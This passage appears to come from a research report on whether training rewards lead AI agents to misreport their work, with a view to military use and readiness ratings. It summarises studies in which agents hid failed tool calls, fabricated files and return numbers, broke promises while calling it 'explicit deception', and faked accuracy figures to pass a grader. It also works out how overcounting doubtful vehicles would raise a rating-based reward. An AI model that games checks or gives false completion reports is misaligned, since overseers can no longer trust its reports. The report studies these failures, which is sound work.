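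### Failed actions reported as successes

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks that, unlike those in OverclaimBench, could not be completed. Each task had broken tools, missing files or files that lacked the needed information. An honest response only had to mention the problem.

When the agents could not open the file they needed, they failed to say so in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another task, the agents had to download a document without a download tool. They left the failure out of their reports in 72.05% of cases, and in 22.27% they wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download. A fabricated file did not count as deceptive if the agent gave any hint that it was artificial.

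OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed every failure when the requested document did not exist, but did not disclose 72.5% of failures when the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against deception explains GPT-5's better results on download tasks. If so, the training did not fully carry over to a very similar situation.

Some of the concealment may have come from the task instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. In three models that Guo and colleagues retested, removing this requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Explicitly telling models to report problems and not guess also helped, but rates of 25% to 50% remained. Military forms with fixed fields could create the same problem if they have no place to mark a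 result as unconfirmed.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models in simulated email, shopping, payment and music applications. It used 477 versions of 257 everyday tasks, each with some pressure that might lead the agent astray, such as a message from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A judge model compared the agent's statements with what the agent had done and learned up to that point. An honestly reported failure did not count as deception.

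In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return items bought on Amazon. The log recorded errors, including login errors, and no successful return, but the agent invented tool outputs and return numbers and reported success.

A third task required an agent to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The run with the fake label scored higher on task completion, so training on that score would have favored it over the honest run.

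Overall, the share of runs the judge found deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 1.73% for GPT-6 Astra. Across all nine models, about 83% of the deceptive runs that the judge could classify involved an explicit false statement. In most of the others, the agent left out something it already knew.

The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and it could not reach a clear verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Zhang and colleagues paired each task with a pressure-free version, but their main results cover only the runs under pressure, so they don't show how much the pressure increased deception.

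Three models appear in both *AgentDecept* and OverclaimBench:

| Model | Judged deceptive in AgentDecept | Misleading in OverclaimBench, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.98% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.84% | 85% (two tasks only) |

The order is the same, but the rates are far apart. According to the judge, Opus 5 never deceived the user about a failed email or purchase, but it falsely claimed a full review in 36 of 100 long reviews. A low rate of misreporting on one benchmark therefore gives a military buyer little assurance about a different kind of work.

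### What users and developers report

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking," meaning that an agent tries to look as though it has done well, even at the expense of doing well. He suspects that it comes from a mixture of habits that earned reward in training and something like motivated reasoning. He does not think that current models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging their users.

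His examples are often mundane. In one, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and told him the task was done. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, a model would typically answer at once that it had not, so the information was available but missing from the report.

Greenblatt also tried to force accurate completion reports by letting an agent stop only after it wrote that it had finished the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. An agent that must write "mission complete" before it can close a task could do the same.

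Greenblatt said lack of ability may explain some of these observations. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would become much less severe within a year, but he expected similar behavior to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, which would include much military planning.

Developers now track the problem themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims," and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding traffic. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after OpenAI began rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet they misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

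OpenAI's safety overview for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's low rate in *AgentDecept*, but the flags cover more than misreporting, so the result does not show that false completion claims fell by half.

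The improvement did not last into the next version. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a story Reuters also carried. The Journal's article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes pushed ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

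GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but its reports were not more honest. The decision also shows that a developer can detect the problem before release and act on it. That protects military users only if OpenAI also runs the tests on its government versions.

### Why the rates do not identify a cause

The same false statement could come from an agent that learned to please a careless grader or from one that lost track of its work. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in about 48% of the misreporting episodes they found, even with access to the conversation.

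Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons agents might misreport their work even if training doesn't specifically reward false reports. Models learn to give fluent, complete answers, and an agent may keep doing so when its tools fail. The agent may also treat tool errors as minor glitches, because they often appear as a short line of text with no instructions about what to do next.

Smyth and colleagues found another possible source of error when they gave a model a single defective proof to check. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said it had checked every line. It may have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of reading the page. A maintenance agent could similarly describe a vehicle's usual condition instead of the one recorded in the inspection.

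Looking inside a model might help separate these explanations, but the available evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize deceptive reports from a model's internal activity, and the one for false statements performed well. But the activity came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts, so it can't show what the original agent represented when it wrote its report. To test whether rewards cause misreporting, researchers need to change the training and compare the resulting models.

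### From coding reports to operational reports

Users can settle many disputes about a coding agent's work by checking its log, which shows which files the agent opened and what each test returned. A defense agent's log would consist largely of other people's accounts, such as a driver's message or a clerk's receipt, so a report could match the log exactly and still be wrong. Comparing the report with the log would catch misreports, but it would protect the user less than it does in software.

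Developers also find out quickly when a program doesn't work. In some of the misreports Tang and colleagues describe, an agent said a feature worked and the developer replied at once that it still failed. A supply officer might not learn about a missing truck until the next day, and by then might not connect the shortage with the agent's report. Complaints from military users could therefore be rare even if misreports were common.

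Other differences could raise or lower the rate itself. In *AgentDecept*, messages from an authority accounted for the largest number of deceptive runs in most models, though there may have been more tasks of that type. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a supposed compliance notice and left certain songs off a playlist without telling the user, who had asked for all of them. Defense agents would receive orders from several levels of command, and some would conflict. But a headquarters can demand more evidence than most software users do. If every delivery in a report needs a receipt number that the staff can look up, an agent would find it much harder to claim a delivery that never happened.

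## Evidence that training causes the misreporting

To test whether training causes misreporting, researchers would ideally train two copies of an agent on the same missions, reward one for favorable reports and the other for accurate ones, and compare each copy's reports with its logs. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a defense agent. The closest studies compare models before and after reinforcement learning, or under different rewards. Most measure cheating on software tests or similar misconduct, and only a few look at what a model reported.

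### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If one agent does careful work because its users want it, and another does so because the grader rewards it, nobody can tell them apart by watching as long as the grader rewards careful work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They were measuring reward-seeking, which is behavior that changes with what the model believes the grader rewards.

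The researchers used fine-tuning to teach the model the grader's preference, because a capable model may recognize a statement of that preference in the prompt as a test. They first described a fictional world in which the automatic grader for OpenAI's models rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A language model expanded this description into a large set of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Neither set showed an AI model acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it. Both copies then attempted the same task.

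The leadership's preference is there because an earlier version of the method, which described one party at a time, gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. When the documents put two parties in direct conflict, the model can't satisfy both. If R is the rate of some behavior, the measure is

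gap = R(grader favors it, other party opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, other party favors it).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on the other two main evaluations.

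They then used the promise task to measure honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding assignment without that tool, so it must either break the promise or fail. Each rate in the table comes from about 300 attempts.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
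|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore barely changed the rate, and most of the gap comes from the drop after learning that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest overall. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

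In one attempt, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run only the software tests and wrote "This is explicit deception." It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

In a second evaluation, which is closer to misreporting, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies numbers in a regulatory report. Again, the two copies of the early checkpoint falsified the report at similar rates, while the two copies of the late checkpoint did so at very different rates.

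The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat from the originals. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding problems with tests they could edit, and both learned to change the tests instead of solving the problems. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about a grader,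 and a reward-seeker can behave well when it believes that good behavior earns the reward.

The o3 result comes from a single run of one model, and the honesty experiment compared only two checkpoints from that run. The run did not include safety training, so a released model could behave differently. OpenAI did not train a parallel version with a different reward, so something else that changed during the run could have caused the shift. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, including better recall of the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the result. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, far simpler than planning a week of convoys.

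Anthropic has found related signs inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, the model represents easily exploited training environments differently from others, and this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation at least partly to earn reward.

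### Cheating before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue whatever the grader checks, models trained with more of it should cheat more when they can. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading an answer file left in a neighboring folder. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

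One of R1-Zero's exploits was an overclaim. The model had to prepare data, train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that it only checked for three numbers and a file with the right name. It then reported plausible but made-up accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the program. The submission passed every automatic check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. In its reasoning, the model described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. A supply agent could do the same with a delivery form if the form only had to contain a quantity and a receipt number.

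Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. V3 had learned from curated answers that probably showed ordinary, honest work, a stage that R1-Zero lacked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited a shortcut on the benchmark's standard tasks, even though its developer also uses reinforcement learning. Other parts of a model's training can evidently suppress the behavior, but models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

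In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained the same models themselves, which avoided the problem of mismatched models. They used small grid worlds with an observed score, which the agent's reward depends on, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. In one world, a shortcut through a hazardous area lowers the hidden score even when no supervisor is there to penalize it. Reinforcement learning on the observed score widened the gap between the two scores in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes).

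The gap existed even without this training. In the world with the shortcut, GPT-5-mini, which Çağatan and Zhao tested but did not train, averaged 28.09 on the observed score and 13.39 on the hidden one. They attribute the widening of the gap to a lack of exploration, in which a model that is already fairly competent quickly finds a strategy that earns reward and settles on it before trying a safer one. Using larger models, prompting for exploration and crediting individual steps in more detail did not solve the problem. These agents only move around a grid and never describe their work, so the experiment supports the general claim about flawed rewards but provides no direct evidence about reports.

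### Training on an audience's approval

Some rewards depend on whether people like what a model writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to compete for simulated audiences in three settings. In each, they measured how well the model did and how often it wrote something false or harmful.

| What the model competed for | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
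| Votes | 4.9% in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

The false claims increased even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative changes, so an increase of 188.6% nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but a model that rarely spread any would still do so rarely.

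This is the closest civilian parallel to a mission-success signal because the model is rewarded when a reader makes a favorable decision based on text the model wrote. An officer who marks a mission complete after reading the agent's report is in the same position as a customer who buys after reading an advertisement. Deception increased in El and Zou's experiments without being rewarded directly, because readers responded well to it and couldn't check it. The result also suggests that instructing a defense agent to report honestly would not reliably cancel out a reward for good news.

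The parallel is limited because the models made claims about products, candidates and events, not about their own work, so they had no log of their actions that contradicted what they wrote. They also competed with other sellers and candidates. A supply agent usually has no rival, although it would if a headquarters let two agents submit competing plans or status reports and kept the one it preferred. Finally, the simulated customers didn't complain later if a claim proved false, whereas a brigade staff would complain if its water never arrived, and a developer could include such complaints in the reward. The result is good evidence that rewarding approval can increase false statements, but the percentages can't be used to forecast how often military reports would be false.

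### When learned cheating spreads to other behavior

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two open models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

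The researchers trained the models on difficult programming problems with three known exploits, one of which ends the program with a success code before any test runs. To find out whether cheating itself caused the later misbehavior, they trained comparison models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. This is a better control than the o3 and DeepSeek studies had.

All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also told them not to use the exploits. The misbehavior spread much less consistently. In a test that gave models the chance to frame a colleague, two runs of the smaller Olmo model did so in 65% and 39% of cases after learning about the exploits from documents and then using them in training. But its comparison model had also drifted toward misbehavior, so the overall increase in misbehavior was not clearly significant.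 The larger Olmo model showed a significant overall increase. In another setup, the larger GPT-OSS model's overall rate of misbehavior fell significantly.

A side result from runs with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, is more relevant to reporting. In the arithmetic-puzzle experiments, a similar penalty made admissions of failure more consistent. Here, models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem more often than that of models trained without it, which more often reasoned openly about the exploit. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the models trained with the penalty had memorized the exploit and no longer needed to reason about it. It is also possible that the penalty kept the wording close to that of the starting model, which wrote like a programmer solving a problem,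 while the reward changed what the code did.

In these runs, the model's written reasoning gave a false account of how it did the work, though that reasoning was not a report to a user, and a training setting affected how often this happened. If this result and the one from the puzzles both hold for defense agents, the penalty could keep an agent writing in an honest style without keeping its work honest. A developer would have to compare reports with logs to notice.

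### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

Training a general-purpose agent involves many kinds of tasks, each with its own grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

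Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all use one supply simulator, a habit that suits only that simulator, such as always sending the first truck by the northern road, can earn reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that suits only one task can earn reward only 100 times. But a habit of working out what the grader will check, and then providing it, can still earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

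*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training allows it to dominate by the end. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

Honest work is also a general strategy. An agent that does what its users want will earn as much reward as a reward-seeking agent wherever the grader is accurate. Varied training therefore favors reward-seeking over honesty only if some graders are wrong, though a larger collection of tasks will probably contain more graders that are wrong somewhere. The o3 results fit this account, but OpenAI did not test it by comparing more and less varied versions of the run.

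Training can also strengthen traits that no grader looks at. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average ∝ Cov(reward, trait),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Take eight attempts at the resupply run, of which four earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0. Three of the rewarded attempts and one of the others end with a brisk, confident report. The covariance is 3/8 − (4/8 × 4/8) = 1/8. Because it is positive, training makes confident reports more common even though the grader never reads them.

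In a simulation with a simple policy, traits that correlated with high-quality actions became more common and traits that correlated negatively with them became rarer, closely matching the equation. The same pressure acts against admissions of failure, but the arithmetic-puzzle experiments showed that it doesn't always determine how real models end up behaving.

Training can't reinforce a trait that never appears in any attempt, however strongly it would correlate with reward. This helps explain why some experiments have failed to produce reward hacking.

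### Experiments that found little or no effect

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes trying to produce reward hacking and mostly failing. It built a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on them, varying the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of tries. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this measure overstated the cheating, because many of the apparent cheats were genuine but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

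The group then directly taught four models to cheat by fine-tuning them on 371 examples of 13 exploits, and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed similar ability to cheat, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS was much more inclined to cheat, exploiting about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

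The reward-seeking result also did not appear in another model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not make the model side with the grader more. This was a small course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they needed many adjustments before the documents reliably changed what a model believed. Still, Olmo is one of the few models on which outsiders can make this comparison, and the result is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run has the same effect as o3's.

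Several conditions could explain why the experiments disagree:

- **The model family.** Qwen was less inclined to cheat than GPT-OSS in EleutherAI's tests. But the families don't fall into a fixed order. When Golechha and colleagues taught models about the exploits through documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat in training and neither GPT-OSS model did.
- **The chance of discovery.** Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model has tried. Golechha and colleagues got all four models to cheat by describing the exploits in the prompt. Without those hints, they had to encourage the Olmo models to explore more.
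- **The difficulty of honest work.** Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent cheating after they switched to problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time. In Thaman's benchmark, too, models that were honest on ordinary tasks cheated more on harder ones.
- **The training environment.** Olmo 3 shows no measurable reward-seeking after its developers' own training, yet it learned to cheat when Golechha and colleagues gave it tests with known holes. The same model can come out differently depending on how well the graders work.

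EleutherAI's runs are less reassuring about reports than about code because exploits were scarce in them. If a model finds a particular coding exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and each training step uses 512 attempts, the exploit will appear about once every 20 steps, which gives training little to reinforce. The agents in the previous section, however, already wrote false completion claims in ordinary use, so training with a grader that accepts such claims would have examples to reinforce from the first step. This is an inference, since EleutherAI did not train models on reports, but it suggests that misreporting could spread faster than the coding exploits EleutherAI was trying to produce.

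### From these models to a military one

How much this evidence applies to a military model depends on how that model is trained. TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B received no reward for missions, so the main concern with models like them is what they inherit from a vendor's model. The o3 result shows that a commercial model can become more responsive to graders during its vendor's training. Højmark and colleagues did not test the effects of the vendor's safety training or of later military fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much of that responsiveness would remain after both.

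EleutherAI's comparison applies more directly to EdgeRunner 20B, a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS 20B cheated readily on new problems after training on a few hundred bad examples. Military manuals are not examples of cheating, so there is no reason to expect the same result from training on them. But a collection of past staff reports could contain many inflated ones, and a GPT-OSS model might generalize from those more readily than a Qwen model would.

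The documents could also change what the model believes about the people and programs that judge it. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's honesty using only texts about what its grader wanted. A military collection might include both regulations that demand accurate reporting and accounts of officers who lost promotions for reporting bad news. It is unclear which of these, if either, would influence a model. That would depend on whether the model connected commanders and inspectors with its own grader. A developer could find out by running the same honesty test before and after the fine-tuning.

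The evidence becomes more relevant if a developer uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on reports or forms. R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures show how an agent can satisfy a form without doing the work, and El and Zou's results show false statements increasing when the reward is readers' approval. Both suggest that a defense agent under the same kind of reward would overclaim more after training than before, though they don't show how much more. Staff who check reports against receipts could reduce the effect considerably, while a mission that usually fails could increase it, because the agent would then find it hard to earn the reward honestly.

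Reinforcement learning in a combat simulator, of the kind Smack Technologies uses, differs most from these experiments if the reward comes from the simulator's true state. The grid-world agents show that such training can still go wrong when the score leaves out something the designer cares about, such as a hazard on the shortest route. This would produce a bad plan, but not necessarily a false report about it. The spread of misbehavior from cheating to other conduct is the finding least certain to carry over to defense agents. It varied between models and even between two runs of the same model, so a developer who found reward hacking in a simulator would have to test the model's reports separately.

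## Readiness ratings as a training signal

A readiness rating is a graded judgment of whether a unit has the people, equipment and training for its mission. US units produce one at least monthly, which would make it a convenient reward for an agent that helps manage maintenance or training. But units calculate the rating largely from their own data, so an agent that helps prepare the report could raise the rating without improving the unit. No public source describes an agent trained this way, so the conclusions about agents below are inferred from how units produce their ratings and what auditors have found.

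### How a unit gets its rating

Unit commanders submit reports through the Defense Readiness Reporting System, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Code's *Readiness reporting system* section requires the system to measure readiness in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner." The current rules, in the Department of Defense's *Readiness Reporting Guidance for the Defense Readiness Reporting System* (2024), call for a report on the unit's resources and an assessment of its missions.

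The resource report produces an overall grade, the C-level. A C-1 unit can undertake its full wartime missions, a C-2 unit most of them, and a C-3 unit many of them. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake them. A C-5 unit is unavailable because of a directed change, such as a switch to new equipment. The C-level depends on four component levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011) gives the main formulas and the cutoffs between levels, though the Joint Staff may have revised some of them since.

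| Component | Main calculation | Level 1 from | Level 2 from | Level 3 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel (P) | People available ÷ people required | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Equipment on hand (S) | Essential items possessed ÷ wartime requirement | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Equipment condition (R) | Working items ÷ items on hand | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Training (T) | Tasks trained to standard ÷ tasks required | 85% | 70% | 55% |

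Units round each percentage to a whole number, and anything below the level 3 minimum is level 4. The equipment condition minimums are lower for aircraft, at 75%, 60% and 50%. For most units, the C-level equals the worst of the four components, so a unit at level 3 in equipment condition and level 1 in everything else is rated C-3. The Navy's rules differ slightly.

For the mission assessment, commanders judge whether the unit can perform each of its mission-essential tasks to a set standard. Under the 2024 guidance, they should consider training, demonstrated performance and certification, but also "experience" and "judgment." The two parts of the report constrain each other, because a unit at C-3 or C-4 can't rate itself fully capable of its core mission.

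The 2011 instruction let commanders subjectively raise or lower the C-level, though they could not change the four components. In 2019, Congress ordered the Joint Chiefs to prohibit subjective upgrades unless a general or admiral in the chain of command grants a waiver, according to the notes in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon's 2024 guidance also applies the ban to downgrades.

The ban leaves room for judgment in the data behind the rating. Under the 2011 instruction, most equipment counts as ready if it is safe to use and can do what it was designed for, and somebody has to decide whether a worn transmission meets that test. A service may also let its units count equipment they expect to have ready within their response time, which can be up to 72 hours. An agent could therefore change the C-level without overriding it, by influencing which vehicles count as ready.

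### Mission-capable rates

For aircraft, the most familiar readiness figure is the mission-capable rate. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to

mission-capable rate = aircraft that can fly at least one of their missions ÷ aircraft the unit possesses.

The fully mission-capable rate counts only aircraft that can perform all their missions. A third figure, aircraft availability, uses the whole fleet as its denominator, including aircraft in storage or waiting for major repairs.

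Suppose the Air Force has ten tankers, two in a repair depot and eight with a unit. Six of the eight can carry cargo, four of those six can also refuel other aircraft, and three of those four can do everything. The mission-capable rate is 75%, the fully mission-capable rate is 37.5%, and availability is 60%. A commander planning a refueling operation needs to know that four tankers can refuel, which none of these figures shows.

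GAO found that a tanker that can't refuel other aircraft may still count as mission capable if it can carry cargo or patients. In January 2025, the Air Force command responsible for tankers told units to stop counting KC-46A tankers as mission capable if they could not refuel other aircraft. Before then, an agent rewarded on the mission-capable rate would have received the same reward for a tanker that could only carry cargo as for one that could refuel, even if every report was accurate.

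### What auditors found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Management of Repairs to Bradley Fighting Vehicles* (2026) documents the clearest recent case of inaccurate ratings. The audit covered 117 of the armored vehicles, which a brigade had used in Europe in 2023. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the brigade listed 96 of them as fully mission capable when it turned them in. A joint inspection then found all 117 unfit for use. One vehicle listed as fully mission capable had 36 faults.

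If those Bradleys had been the only equipment in the calculation, the brigade would have been rated R-2 under the 2011 bands using its own figure of 82%, and R-4 using the inspectors' figure of zero.

The brigade's commander told the auditors that most of the vehicles could "run, shoot, and communicate" and so counted as mission capable. The error may therefore reflect a looser standard rather than an attempt to deceive. Either way, the Army had to take 97 replacement Bradleys from its stocks in Germany for the next unit, and by July 2025 it had repaired only 51 of the original 117 to its maintenance standard.

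An older audit found a similar problem in the Marine Corps. According to Defense Daily's *US Marine Aviation Commanders Failing to Report Accurate Readiness Rates*, the inspector general reported in 2018 that nine of ten squadron commanders had misreported how many of their aircraft were ready. Neither audit gives an error rate for the whole military, since each covers only a few units.

Official figures also contain plenty of bad news. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, only one in four F-35 fighters is fully mission capable. Shephard Media's *GAO highlights the need for more commercial data and availability improvements* reports that mission-capable rates have declined since 2015 for 16 of 18 types of Army and Marine ground vehicle. These results show that the reporting system can register large problems, so it would be wrong to assume that every rating is inflated,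 but they don't show that the figures are accurate.

### Training on past reports

Readiness data could enter an agent's training in two ways, and errors in the data would have different effects in each. The first is imitation, where a developer could train a model on past maintenance records and the status units reported for each vehicle, so that it learns to fill in the status for new records.

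A model trained to imitate past ratings learns how often each status follows a given set of faults. If units wrongly listed vehicles with a certain brake fault as fully mission capable 60% of the time, the model will learn to assign that status a probability of about 60%. If the software always picks the most likely status, it will list every vehicle with that fault as fully mission capable. An error that units made 40% of the time would disappear in the same way. Imitation therefore removes some scattered mistakes but preserves common ones and can make them more frequent. More data from the same units would not correct the common mistakes.

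Developers normally test such a model against past reports held back from training, which would also hide the problem. Suppose a developer tested two models on the 117 Bradleys. The first copies the brigade's reports exactly and scores 100%, although the inspectors would reject its answer for 96 vehicles. The second matches the inspectors exactly but scores 18%, because it agrees with the brigade on only the 21 vehicles not listed as fully mission capable. The developer would choose the first model even though the second is more accurate.

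A change of definition can cause errors even when every past report was correct. A model trained on KC-46A records from before 2025 would learn to rate a tanker as mission capable when it could carry cargo but not refuel other aircraft. A developer would have to relabel the older records or leave them out.

### Rewarding a high rating

The second way is to use the rating as a reward. Unlike a model trained to imitate examples, an agent rewarded for a high rating can benefit from errors that those examples don't contain, as long as the errors raise the rating and the grader accepts them.

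Suppose a unit has 100 vehicles. Mechanics are sure that 87 are serviceable and ten are not, but they are unsure about the other three, perhaps because of an intermittent warning light. R-1 begins at 90%, so the unit reaches it only by counting all three as serviceable. Each of the three has an independent 50% chance of being serviceable, and the agent earns 1 if the unit is rated R-1 and 0 if not. An agent that has each vehicle checked and reports the result earns the reward only when all three pass, so its average reward is 0.125. An agent that counts all three without checking always earns 1, which is 0.875 more than the agent that checks.

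The next table repeats the calculation for units with different numbers of vehicles known to be serviceable. The last column uses a proportional reward, equal to the share of vehicles reported as ready.

| Known serviceable | Doubtful | Gain from overcounting, R-1 reward | Gain from overcounting, proportional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 87 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.015 |
| 88 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
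| 89 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| 94 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 |

Under the R-1 reward, overcounting raises the reward only for units with 87, 88 or 89 vehicles known to be serviceable, and the three gains add up to 1.5. Under a proportional reward, overcounting would gain each unit about 0.015, which also comes to about 1.5 over 100 units spread evenly across the range. The threshold concentrates the incentive on the few units close enough to cross it, where a doubtful vehicle matters most to the rating.

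A proportional reward is not necessarily safer. Standard GRPO rescales advantages within each group, so if the attempts in a group differ only in how they count the doubtful vehicles, a gain of 0.015 can affect training as strongly as a gain of 0.875. Training could then encourage overcounting in every unit, not only in those near a rating cutoff.

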